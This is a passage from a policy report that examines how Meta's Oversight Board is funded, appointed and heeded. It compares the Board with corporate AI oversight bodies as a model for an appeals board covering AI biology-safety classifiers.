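- Access to information: the reviewers can obtain material that the sponsor would rather keep, such as a classifier's rules or records of what it has blocked.
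- Choice of cases and publication: the reviewers decide what to examine and can publish their findings without the sponsor's permission.

A reviewer's independence and access to information do not always go together. The anonymous author who tested Fable 5 with exam questions needed no permission to choose the questions or publish the results, but could not see the classifier's rules. Anthropic has shown SecureBio confidential material, but could decline to do so next time.

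For a board reviewing knowledge restrictions, information is the hardest thing to get independently of the developer. Even a board with its own money and freely chosen members would still have to ask the developer what it had filtered out of the training data or made the model unlearn.

### How Meta set up its Board

Yoshino and Lemos call Meta's Board the largest experiment so far in independent oversight of a platform. Meta, which was still Facebook at the time, put distance between itself and the Board in five steps:

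1. Facebook wrote a charter. In the version that the Oversight Board publishes, the charter sets out the Board's authority, scope and procedures and provides for an independent, irrevocable trust.
2. In October 2019 Facebook created the trust in the US state of Delaware. Most trusts hold property for particular people, but this one holds it for a purpose. As Business Law Today (2019) explains, Delaware law lets the founder divide roles among the trustees and change, or in some cases remove, their usual legal duties. How well the trust protects the Board therefore depends heavily on the wording of the trust agreement.
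3. Between three and six individual trustees make the trust's main decisions. A corporate trustee, which must be a bank or trust company, holds the money.
4. The trust owns a company, Oversight Board LLC. Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) explained that the agreement behind this company would allow it to sign contracts with Board members and employ staff separately from Facebook. The individual trustees automatically become its managers.
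5. Facebook picked the first co-chairs, and they and the company jointly chose the other founding members. Since then a committee of the Board has selected candidates, whom the trustees appoint. Members serve three-year terms, according to Young Conaway, a law firm that advised Oversight Board LLC.

Meta bars its employees, their spouses and its former employees from joining the Board, and says it cannot fire members. Under the charter, the trustees may not remove a member because of a decision about a post, so a member who votes against Meta is fairly safe from removal until her term ends. Meta instead has influence over the trustees.

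Under the current trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2026), Meta appoints the individual trustees, though it may not pick a serving Board member. A trustee's first term lasts two years and later terms last three. Meta can direct a trustee to resign, with or without cause, during the last six months of any term and the first twelve months of any term after the first, which together cover 18 of the 36 months in a three-year term. Meta can also remove a trustee once anyone has filed a formal complaint with law enforcement accusing the trustee of gross negligence or similar misconduct, whether or not the complaint succeeds. Meta names the chair, whose vote decides ties among the six trustees.

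Some of these terms used to restrict the company more. Under Facebook's *Oversight Board Third Deed of Amendment* (2020), the company could remove a trustee as chair only for breaking the rules of the role, and only if the corporate trustee agreed. Meta no longer needs such a reason, but a majority of the individual trustees must agree. The original agreement, Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), allowed up to eleven individual trustees. An amendment in December 2025 appears to have given Meta twelve months, rather than six, to direct a reappointed trustee to resign, but the published text still shows both figures.

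Meta could in principle use these powers to influence Board members through their renewals. The managers who decide whether to end a member's contract or refuse another term need the trustees' consent, but those managers are the individual trustees, so the requirement involves nobody new. A member who wants a second term therefore depends on people whom Meta chose and can, for much of the time, dismiss. Meta is not known to have punished a member this way, and the trustees, who include a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School, might well refuse to take part. Still, they lack the protection that Yoshino and Lemos recommend for overseers, removal only for cause.

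Changing the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the Board's members. Meta can also veto changes to the trust agreement. According to the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), the trust agreement prevails if the governing documents conflict, followed by the company agreement, the charter and the bylaws. The trust agreement, which gives Meta its powers over the trustees, therefore overrides the charter, which defines the Board's authority.

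The Board can publish more freely than it can obtain information. Meta receives monthly accounts from the trust, but the Board often has to rely on Meta being willing to answer its questions. In 2021 the Board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal. Platformer, a technology newsletter, has reported that Meta does not always provide the data the Board needs to check whether the company is following its recommendations. This problem would be worse for a board overseeing AI models, because only the developer can show what a filter removed, whereas anyone can look at a deleted post once its author shares it.

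The Board chooses its own cases from users' appeals and Meta's referrals, and it publishes criticism of the company. On 20 October 2026 it accused Meta of "recurrent enforcement failures" around the US midterms and Brazil's presidential election, according to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026). It did so while its funding after 2028 was in doubt, which suggests that dependence on Meta's money has not silenced it. This does not rule out a subtler effect, because outsiders cannot see which criticisms the Board decided not to make. A Platformer article about a ruling on anti-trans posts, which it considered lenient, suggested that the Board's independence may be waning.

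### What an irrevocable trust protects

Meta put $130 million into the Oversight Board's trust at its creation in 2019. It later agreed to add $150 million, which Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* dates to 2022. The Board presented this addition as part of a commitment to ongoing support, and the trust's chair called it "a vote of confidence". In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*.

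Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, which relies on unnamed sources, reported that by April 2026 Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly for the year, signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members it might stop paying after 2028. The Board's staff were expecting another round of layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions. Tech Brew's summary of the report adds that ending all funding was not Meta's preferred option.

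In late May the Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced additional funding from Meta to secure the Board's operations through 2028, but did not give the amount (*Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). He also wrote that Meta would keep referring difficult cases to the Board and responding publicly to its recommendations.

It is unclear how much Meta has paid in total. According to press reports in 2026, the Board has received more than $280 million, and $280 million is the sum of the first two contributions. If Meta had also paid everything it promised in 2024, the total would be at least $370 million. Either the reported figure is out of date, or Meta had not yet paid much of what it promised in 2024.

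The trust protects only the money Meta has already paid into it, not money it has only promised. Meta cannot take back what it has paid, but it may swap the trust's assets for others if the trustees determine that they are of equal value. If the trustees conclude that the trust can no longer serve its purpose, they and Meta together choose organisations that protect free expression to receive the remaining money.

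Meta has no duty to pay more, except for certain insurance premiums that the trust cannot afford. The trustees may send Meta a financial report and recommend further funding, but the agreement lets Meta accept or reject the recommendation "in its sole and absolute discretion". According to Tolomia, who cites Engadget, Meta had transferred only half of a smaller portion of the 2028 money while the two sides were still discussing the Board's future. Meta still had the other half, so the trust could not protect it.

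An irrevocable trust protects a board's current decisions better than it protects the board's future. Suppose a board costs $30 million a year and its trust holds $45 million. If a ruling infuriates the sponsor, the board can continue for eighteen months whatever the sponsor does, which is long enough to finish and publish its open cases. But eighteen months of funding won't reassure a scientist deciding whether to leave a university post for a three-year term, and good staff may leave well before the money runs out.

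A permanent endowment would solve this, but it is expensive. At a withdrawal rate of 4% a year, an annual budget of $30 million requires an endowment of $750 million, more than two and a half times Meta's first two contributions combined. A board that heard only biology appeals could be much smaller than Meta's, which would make an endowment more realistic.

The trust also limits how the Board can use its money. The trust's purpose is to support independent decisions and policy advice about content on online platforms, which already allows for companies other than Meta. Another US company could contribute, and by doing so would declare that it intends to follow the Board's decisions about individual pieces of content. Working for AI developers would be harder because Meta would have to approve changes to the Board's legal documents, according to the Engadget report that AInauten reposted.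 Meta has agreed to such changes before, when the trust funded a body to settle content disputes in Europe. It may be less willing to help its competitors in AI, particularly because Board members have received confidential briefings on how Meta's moderation works.

The trustees could not easily get around this, because they need Meta's consent to form a new company or to move money to another trust with a similar purpose. Platformer describes a possible break with Meta in which the trust would create a new entity to work for other platforms, but even that would apparently need Meta's signature. AI developers who wanted a similar board would probably do better to set up their own trust than to wait for Meta to release this one.

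### Other companies' boards that ended

Most boards that companies have created had much less protection than Meta's, and several ended early.

Google announced an outside advisory council on AI ethics in March 2019 and cancelled it nine days later, before the council had met. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one of its eight members, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google had chosen all the members itself, so no separate appointing body could defend her appointment or replace her.

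DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, created a panel of independent reviewers in 2016 to scrutinise DeepMind Health's work with British hospitals. The reviewers commissioned outside experts and published annual reports in 2017 and 2018 that included criticism. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that its main health team would move into Google, and the panel ended. The panel had good access and freedom to publish, but nothing obliged Google to keep it after the reorganisation.

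In 2019 the ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, recommended against putting face recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards, following the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to put such drones in schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The resignations were probably more effective than the vote, but each member can resign only once.

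Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council in December 2022, less than two months after Elon Musk bought the company. The council was a purely advisory body of about 100 civil society groups and experts. Twitter told members by email shortly before they were due to meet company staff.

None of these four bodies had a large fund that its sponsor could not withdraw. Meta's Board has one, held in a trust, and the Board has survived Meta's move away from fact-checking and proactive moderation. The trust is a plausible reason, because closing the Board would not have returned the money Meta had already paid. But one surviving board is weak evidence, and Meta's Board is also far larger and better known than the other four, so closing it would attract more criticism.

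DeepMind's case may be the most relevant to a board that reviews hazard criteria. AI developers reorganise often, and a new research head or a merger could end a board even if no one objected to its findings. A founding agreement could address this by binding successors and requiring notice, such as two years, before the developer can close the board.

### What AI developers have now

Oversight at AI developers is mostly internal, and the companies commit to little of it in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve developers with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found that mechanisms for independent oversight were largely absent. Seven developers scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was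 also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. The scores are based on written commitments, so a company that does more than it promises would score too low.

The low scores do not seem to come from a lack of known methods. In risk governance, the category that includes oversight, a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. This was the widest gap of the four categories. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI may still be being developed.

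OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of company directors. Since September 2024 it has been able to delay a model's release over safety concerns. Meta's Board cannot delay a new product, but OpenAI's own directors decide who sits on the committee. The committee's work is also about whether models are safe enough to release, and OpenAI has described no way for a scientist to ask it to reconsider a block.

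Anthropic says the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. This is an advantage over the Oversight Board's trust, whose trustees Meta appoints. However, shareholders can override Anthropic's trustees. The trust's agreement is also secret, so outsiders cannot check how secure the trustees' budget is or what information Anthropic must give them.

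The trust does not hear appeals either, but it could help create a body that does. The directors it appoints, who form a majority on Anthropic's board, could vote to set up an appeals panel, fund it several years in advance and require management to get their approval before closing it. A biologist could then appeal to a panel that the executives responsible for the classifier could not close on their own.

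In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. If OpenAI used four-month contracts, as in its agreement with Apollo Research, it could decide three times a year whether to renew. An evaluator who needs the next contract has a reason to be cautious about criticizing the company. Longer contracts, or having a third party assign the evaluators, would reduce the problem.

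The outside auditors in that month's White House accord may have the same weakness. The accord is voluntary, and its reported terms include no complaints procedure. Even with good access, an auditor has little security if the company hires it and can replace it.

The table compares the main bodies.

| Body | Appointment and removal | Money | Access to information | Cases and publication | Hears appeals |
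|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Trustees appoint members; Meta appoints trustees | Safe once paid; Meta decides on more | Relies partly on Meta's answers | Chooses cases and publishes rulings | Yes, about posts |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers (2016–2018) | DeepMind | DeepMind | Broad | Published annual reports | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's directors | OpenAI | Internal safety findings | Reviews model releases | No public route |
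| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees choose successors; shareholders can override | Terms not public | Terms not public | Acts by appointing directors | No public route |
| Apollo's evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI signs the contract | Contract lasts four months | Close, on four claims | May publish after OpenAI removes confidential details | No |

Meta's Board is the only body that hears appeals or regularly publishes decisions on individual complaints. The bodies with the best access to AI developers' safety information do not serve users. A developer that wanted to offer appeals on biology restrictions would have to give reviewers the access it now gives safety evaluators, along with protections closer to the Board's.

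### Other ways to pay

However a review board is funded, someone can withdraw the money. The aim is for that person or body to have little interest in how a particular appeal turns out.

Sharing the cost among several developers is the smallest change from Meta's model, and Yoshino now favours it. If five companies each paid $6 million towards a $30 million budget, one that left over a ruling would take away a fifth of the money. The board could survive that, but not if the companies acted together. They might do so over biology restrictions, because a ruling that one developer's block was too broad would put pressure on all of them. Unequal shares would also weaken the protection, since a company that paid half the budget would have nearly as much influence as a single sponsor.

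A levy required by law would give legislators or a regulator, rather than the developers, control of the money. A company that disliked a ruling would then have to lobby for a funding change that also affected all its competitors. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which hears complaints against banks and insurers, works this way. Parliament created it, and the firms fund it through a levy and case fees. A levy run by the industry itself offers much less protection. British newspapers fund their main press regulator, IPSO, through a company that represents publishers, so IPSO still negotiates its budget with those it regulates.

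A government that controls the levy may want tighter restrictions on biology. The US government has already restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models on security grounds. If it also set an appeals board's budget, the board could risk that budget by ruling in favour of foreign virologists. This is a reason to fix the levy for several years at a time rather than let politicians set the budget each year.

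Foundations have no product to protect, and a grant could be enough to start a small panel of biologists. But foundations often change priorities after a few years, and some donors who support AI safety work also invest in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, one of the best known, led Anthropic's first major investment round. A panel that relied on such donors would need to disclose their investments and exclude them from decisions about its members.

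Charging a fee for each case would avoid the need for a large fund. If scientists paid, the fee would shut out people like the virologist in Taiwan, whose university cannot afford an institutional account. If the developer paid for each appeal, as platforms do for certain disputes under EU law, the panel would earn more as complaints increased, which might tempt it to encourage weak ones. Fees are more dangerous when the company can choose among competing panels, because a panel could then attract business by ruling in the company's favour. Commercial biosafety committees have a similar conflict of interest when research institutions hire them.

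The most practical arrangement for a first board may be a shared trust that always holds several years of funding. Each developer would pay its share of the first three years' budget at the start, then add another year's share annually. With an annual budget of $30 million, the trust would need $90 million at the start, about an eighth of the cost of a permanent endowment. A developer could still leave, but the board would have up to three years to replace the money, finish its cases and tell the public why the developer left.

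## How far Meta's Oversight Board has constrained Meta

Secure funding and independent appointments let a board criticise its sponsor, but the sponsor can still ignore the criticism. The power of Meta's Oversight Board to constrain Meta depends on the kind of decision. Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts. It must respond to the Board's recommendations within 60 days, but does not have to adopt them. Many of Meta's largest decisions, such as ending fact-checking in the United States, reach the Board only if Meta asks for advice.

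### Rulings on single posts

Meta appears to have kept its promise to follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. According to the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, Meta has honoured the rulings, and it is not known to have defied one. Anyone who can see the post can check whether Meta has complied. In September 2026 the Board ruled that a fake video of a Scottish politician had to come down, and Meta said it would remove it, according to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026).

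The Board rules on very few posts. In 2024 it received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). This ratio is only a rough guide to a user's chance of a ruling, because Meta refers a few cases itself and the Board can decide several similar appeals together. Most disputes also never reach the Board. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hate-speech rules.

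The number of cases the Board has decided has grown slowly. *Burden of Proof*, by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, counted 74 by December 2023, and Yoshino and Lemos put the number above 200 by July 2026.

The 65 decisions in 2024 consisted of 32 standard rulings, 31 summary rulings and two expedited ones. The Board issues a summary ruling when Meta reverses its decision after the Board has selected the case, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. Meta therefore conceded a mistake in at least 31 of the 65 cases. The Board also overturned Meta in some of the others, but the annual report does not give an overall rate of overturned decisions.

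Even a complete rate would not show how often Meta gets things wrong, because the Board looks for posts that raise difficult or common problems. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put mistaken removals in one quarter of 2025 at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people had posted. If people posted 200 billion items and Meta mistakenly removed 0.05% of them, that would be 100 million mistaken removals in three months.

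For many users, getting the Board to select their case matters more than the ruling. Meta restored a Brazilian post celebrating lesbian couples after the Board picked it for review, according to The Advocate's *Meta mishandled lesbian content on Instagram*. It also restored two videos exposing sexual harassment on public transport in India and Brazil after the Board intervened, according to NDTV Profit's *Fix 'Creepshot' Guidelines For Advocacy, Oversight Board Tells Meta*. Meta's systems automatically closed a report and an appeal about a manipulated video ridiculing a volunteer who promoted menstrual health education. Meta removed that video only after the Board got involved, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*.

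In these cases, the Board's main contribution was to make Meta re-examine its decisions. An AI developer could provide some of the same benefit by having its own staff re-examine disputed blocks, as long as no one reviewed their own decisions. The Board recommended that Meta stop human reviewers from deciding appeals against their own decisions, but Meta has not yet committed to this. In June 2026, its public table of replies, *Oversight Board recommendations*, still listed the idea as "assessing feasibility".

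In emergencies, the Board can expedite a case and decide it within 30 days of accepting it, as it did with a video of a kidnapping during the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. Ordinary cases can take much longer. In March 2026 the Board ruled on a fabricated video about the Israel–Iran conflict of the previous June. TecnoAndroid's *Meta deve rimuovere il deepfake, l'Oversight Board ribalta la scelta* dates the fake video of the Scottish politician to November 2025. The Board ruled on it about ten months later, after the Scottish elections in May. These are examples rather than averages, and the periods include the time users took to report the posts and appeal to Meta first. A virologist with a stalled project could not wait that long for an answer, though she might benefit later if the ruling led to a better rule.

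Until recently, users could not appeal to the Board when they lost a whole account. The Board decided its first such case in June 2026, about an Instagram account that Meta had permanently disabled the year before. It upheld the ban, partly because two posts contained severe threats against a journalist, according to mr-branding's *Oversight Board Highlights Due Process and Transparency Concerns* (2026). But Perez (2026) reports in *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* that the Board also found that Meta's account bans lacked due process and that users had little support when they appealed.

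### What the 75% adoption figure counts

The Board's own records indicate that Meta has finished implementing a much smaller share of the Board's recommendations than the roughly 75% that Board members often say it has adopted.

By 18 August 2025 the Board had made 317 recommendations, which it sorted in its annual report as follows. The last column is a running total of the shares, showing how the adoption rate rises with looser definitions of adoption.

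| Board's category | Number | Share of 317 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented in full, with published proof | 60 | 19% | 19% |
| Implemented in part, with published proof | 47 | 15% | 34% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% | 62% |
| Meta claims it has done this or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% | 77% |
| Declined after a feasibility assessment | 12 | 4% | |
| Declined | 34 | 11% | |
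| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% | |

The categories add up to 315, and the report does not explain the other two recommendations. Its headline figure is 74%, slightly below the 77% in the table. This figure covers a broad category, which the report fairly describes as recommendations that are implemented, in progress or work that Meta reports it already does.

The Board and its co-chair later dropped the qualifications. In its five-year review, published at the end of 2025, the Board wrote that Meta had "implemented 75%" of its recommendations. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* (2026), co-chair Mansour wrote that Meta had implemented 75% "in full or in part". Yet in August 2025 the Board had proof of full or partial implementation for only 34% of its 317 recommendations. To reach 75%, it would have needed proof for about 130 more, and it had added only 32 since its previous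 annual report.

Meta had probably finished between 34% and 49% of the Board's recommendations by August 2025. The lower figure counts only what the Board could verify, while the higher one also counts everything Meta claimed without proof, including things it said it was doing before the Board asked. Some of the 89 recommendations then in progress may have been completed since. The verified share rose to 34% from 27% in December 2023, when Shiffman and colleagues published an earlier breakdown.

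Meta's own count is even looser. By the end of 2025 it had responded to 326 recommendations and had "committed to implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of them. Exploring feasibility only commits Meta to considering an idea, so this figure measures how rarely Meta refuses outright rather than how much it has changed.

Meta's public table shows how much that definition matters. Between July 2025 and 5 June 2026 the company answered 38 recommendations:

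| Meta's reply | Number |
|---|---|
| Implementing in full | 6 |
| Implementing in part | 13 |
| Assessing feasibility | 13 |
| Work Meta already does | 5 |
| No further action | 1 |

Meta's formula counts 32 of the 38 recommendations, or 84%, in the company's favour. But Meta had promised action on only 19, and had not marked any of those as complete. Delay was the more common problem. Mansour complains that a few recommendations have been under assessment for more than two years.

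Meta must reply to the Board's recommendations within 60 days, but its reply need not include a date for action. The Board rates a reply as comprehensive if it addresses the whole recommendation, commits to action and gives a concrete timeline. Shiffman and colleagues found that 53% of Meta's first replies fell short of this standard because they gave no timeline. An AI developer that promised to answer an oversight board would therefore need deadlines for decisions as well as for replies.

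Meta has also marked a recommendation complete without showing that it had met the Board's criteria. In 2024 the Board asked Meta to give researchers quick access to the Meta Content Library, the research tool that replaced CrowdTangle. The Board said it would consider this done when Meta provided a list of former CrowdTangle users and showed that at least 75% had gained access within three weeks. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy, described improvements to the application process, and marked the recommendation complete. For another recommendation, the Board wanted a survey showing that at least 75% of researchers could do their work with the new tool. Meta closed that recommendation without reporting a survey.

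Meta more often proves that it has followed the Board's recommendations when they concern its published rules than when they concern enforcement. In late 2023, rule changes made up 51% of the recommendations with proof of full or partial implementation, and enforcement changes made up 29%. Among recommendations still in progress, rule changes made up 28% and enforcement changes 47%. Shiffman and colleagues, who are members of the Board's staff, explain that anyone can see a new rule, but Meta has to share internal data to prove that its enforcement has changed. They add that enforcement changes also take longer because they depend on several products and systems. A board for AI models would face the same difficulty, since a developer can publish a narrower rule on virology long before its classifier applies the rule correctly.

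Meta has been particularly reluctant to reveal the information that most resembles hazard criteria. The Board asked it to publish the list of people and organisations it treats as "dangerous", or at least some examples, and the Board records that Meta declined after assessing feasibility. The Board also asked what confidence level Meta's classifiers must reach before they remove a post without human review. Meta added general explanations to its website but did not fully meet the request. When the Board asked for the data Meta uses to check how accurately it enforces its rules on violence and incitement, Meta did not provide it. Few of these disclosures would be as risky as publishing the details of a biology filter, so an AI developer would have a stronger reason to refuse.

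### What happened in the main cases

Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, then asked the Board to review the decision. In May the Board upheld the suspension but objected to its indefinite length, because Facebook's rules did not provide for such a penalty. It gave the company six months to choose a proper one. Facebook set a term of two years and allowed Trump back in early 2023. The ruling made Facebook follow a defined procedure but let it choose the length of the penalty.

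The recommendations from the same case had mixed results. In August 2022, Meta created a protocol for handling crises, and the Board has since pressed Meta to use it more quickly. The Board had also asked for figures on restricted accounts by region and country. Meta declared this recommendation complete in its report on the second half of 2025 and pointed to reports it files under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which cover only EU member states.

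The case of Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, shows more clearly what Meta can refuse. In June 2023 the Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which he threatened his political opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts, so he could still reach the same audience. The Board's five-year review describes the ruling on the video but doesn't mention Meta's refusal.

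Cross-check, Meta's programme of extra review for prominent users, was the Board's best chance to examine a whole system. After a whistleblower revealed that the programme existed, the Board obtained details from Meta and made 32 recommendations in December 2022. It found that posts breaking the rules could stay up for days while awaiting further review, and that backlogs sometimes stretched to weeks or months. Meta admitted to "a lack of governance". In March 2023 it agreed to modify the programme, as Roth reported for The Verge.

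Meta later told the Board that review times for 90% of cross-check tasks had fallen by 96% between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. This is one of the largest improvements linked to the Board, but Meta reported the figure itself, and it measures the speed of decisions rather than their fairness.

In October 2026 Meta temporarily deactivated the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, on a weekend of planned nationwide demonstrations. The Board said that No Kings accounts should have been in the cross-check programme, which would probably have prevented the error, according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026).

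Meta told the Board in June 2025 that it had carried out a recommendation to create a framework for protecting elections. At the end of that year, the Board wrote that it had not yet seen the framework in use. After the No Kings error, the Board said it was unclear why Meta's election measures had not led to a much quicker solution. A recommendation can count as implemented well before anyone knows whether the new system works.

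The same is true of labels on AI-generated posts. Meta started adding them in May 2024, after the Board recommended them in a case about an altered video of President Biden. During 29 days that October, users saw labels on more than 360 million items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. They clicked through for more information on 6 million of the Facebook items (about 2%) and 13 million of the Instagram items (about 4%).

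But Meta often depends on users to disclose AI material. The Scottish video had no label, apparently because the person who posted it had not said it was synthetic. In March 2026 the Board made seven recommendations on the subject. Meta replied in May that it would carry out three in part, was assessing two, and already did one. It rejected the remaining one, a separate set of rules for AI content, which Mansour had hoped would bring all the changes together.

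In its next rulings on AI videos, in September, the Board called Meta's rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate". Its members disagreed about what Meta should do with the Scottish video. A majority wanted it removed as hate speech against refugees, but a minority thought the video attacked the views it attributed to the politician, and that political speech deserved more protection. Even a panel made up entirely of experts could disagree in this way when judging a growth protocol.

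### Rules Meta changed without asking

On 7 January 2025, without first consulting the Board, Meta announced its largest change in content policy since the Board began work. It ended its US fact-checking programme, relaxed its hate-speech rules and stopped looking proactively for many kinds of violation. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta's new hate speech policies*, Mark Zuckerberg and a small group of advisers were reportedly behind the changes.

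The Board delayed four open hate speech cases so that it could question Meta about the new rules. In April it decided that two posts about transgender people could stay up. NZ Herald's *Anti-trans posts pass muster under Meta's new hate-speech rules* reports that the majority found the posts broke neither the old rules nor the new ones, because they did not directly attack people over their gender identity. A minority thought the posts would have broken the old rules. GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, condemned the decision, while a conservative legal group said the posts were not hate speech.

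The majority found the posts acceptable under either set of rules, so the ruling did not require Meta to reverse anything it had announced in January. The Board put its objections into recommendations instead. According to Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025), the Board said Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" and urged the company to examine their possible harms.

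The Board asked Meta to report publicly on the risks to LGBTQ people and to populations outside the West, and to update the Board every six months. It also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy. Meta replied on 20 June 2025 that it was assessing the feasibility of these requests, and its table still listed them as under assessment in June 2026. Assessing whether a word can be deleted should not take a year, so the delay probably reflects reluctance rather than technical difficulty.

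The Board had even less power over fact-checking. Users appeal against decisions about posts, so they could not use an appeal to challenge whether Meta should employ fact-checkers. The Board can write an opinion on a general policy, but only if Meta requests one. In November 2025, ten months after the US announcement, Meta requested an opinion on expanding Community Notes to other countries. Under Community Notes, users write notes on potentially misleading posts.

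The Board warned in March 2026 that community notes could appear too late and reach too few people, and advised Meta to exclude countries with repressive governments, armed conflict or approaching elections, or delay expansion there. Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, points out that the opinion did not tell Meta to stop the expansion. Meta replied in June that it would follow the advice in part. The request let the Board influence how Meta expanded the system abroad, but not address whether Meta should have replaced fact-checking at home.

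Some members of Congress wrote to Zuckerberg that the Board "is rendered toothless" when Meta does not follow its own principles. Carozza replied to critics that nobody should expect Meta to do everything the Board recommends, and that users would lose most if Board members resigned. Resigning probably would have left individual users worse off. But the January changes affected far more posts than the Board has ever reviewed, and the Board could not delay them or make Meta justify them beforehand.

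A board with the same powers over Anthropic could have ruled on particular biology questions after Fable 5 users complained, and it could have recommended a narrower classifier. But it would have had no say in the decision to launch with the broad block.

### What Meta might have done anyway

Even a recommendation that Meta fully carried out may not have changed its behaviour. Some of the Board's first recommendations concerned work already under way. In *Facebook's Response to the Oversight Board's First Set of Recommendations*, Clegg (2021) committed the company to action on 11 of 17, and wrote that it had already acted on several of them. The Board's effect on AI labels is also uncertain. It published its decision on the Biden video on 5 February 2024, and Meta announced plans to label AI-generated images the next day, too soon for the decision to have been the only cause. The Board may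 still have influenced how widely Meta applied the labels.

New laws have had a similar effect. Meta has closed transparency recommendations partly by citing reports required by EU law. It is hard to know how much the Board added in those cases, although its earlier requests may have helped show regulators what information was missing.

Measurements taken after a rule change do not settle the question either. One of the Board's successes concerns "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta had been removing posts that used it to refer to people on its list of dangerous individuals, and the word accounted for more removals than any other. After Meta relaxed the rule, the Board's data team compared March–August 2024 with October 2024–April 2025 and found 19.5% more daily posts containing the word among posts with over 50,000 views. The later period included war in Lebanon and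 the fall of the Syrian government, either of which could have made people use the word more. The Board did not report a comparison group that would separate these effects from that of the rule change.

Meta bases most of its assessments on internal data, which outsiders cannot check. The Board can examine some changes independently with the Meta Content Library, but the library is less useful for checking enforcement because the relevant posts may already be gone.

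The evidence for influence is stronger when Meta first defended a decision and then changed course. During the Iranian protests of 2022, Meta removed posts with a slogan about Iran's supreme leader at the time that literally means "death to Khamenei". The Board argued that protesters were using it to mean "down with Khamenei". Meta accepted this and allowed the slogan during the protests. Posts containing it then rose by 29% on Instagram, measured across the same pages, groups and accounts. The size of the increase could reflect events in Iran, but the Board's decision is a plausible cause of the new policy.

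The Board's persistence also seems to have worked. From its early cases onwards, it urged Meta to tell users which rule they had broken, and Meta has done so since 2024. Since early 2025, Meta has also let users who commit a first minor violation avoid a strike on their account by completing a short educational exercise, an alternative to penalties that the Board proposed in its first policy opinion. Nearly 3 million people started an exercise in the first three months. Meta might have made both changes eventually without the Board, but the Board had repeatedly asked for these specific changes.

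A case about breast cancer posts is the closest parallel to an appeal against an AI safety classifier. Meta's automated systems had removed posts that showed nudity to raise awareness of symptoms. After the Board criticised this in 2021, Meta introduced a classifier to recognise such posts. Over 28 days in 2023, the classifier sent an additional 1,000 posts to human reviewers instead of having them removed automatically. That is a small number for Instagram, and the Board later took up another breast cancer case and kept pressing for improvement. Still, an appeal about individual posts led Meta to change an automated system, and a virologist wrongly blocked by an AI classifier would want the same result from an appeal.

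Academic assessments of the Board are divided. In a 2022 review of the literature, David Wong and Luciano Floridi credited it with making moderation more transparent, influencing policy through recommendations and being willing to overrule Meta, but considered its narrow jurisdiction and limited impact serious weaknesses. The law article that called the Board "a made-up body" is more critical of its claim to legitimacy. *Burden of Proof* has the most detailed account of implementation, but the people who wrote it helped to run the process they were assessing. None of these works measures what Meta would have done without the Board, and no other company is under such a board, so there is no obvious comparison.

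The Board has probably improved some rules and sped up some changes that Meta was already considering. There is much less evidence that it can stop Meta's leaders from doing something they have decided to do.

### Testing AI models without permission

The Board did not need any company's agreement for its July 2026 study of ten AI models. The models came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, and MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026) also lists the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Meta had no role in the research. It had given the Board $13 million in new funding, according to a Reuters report relayed by Social Media Today.

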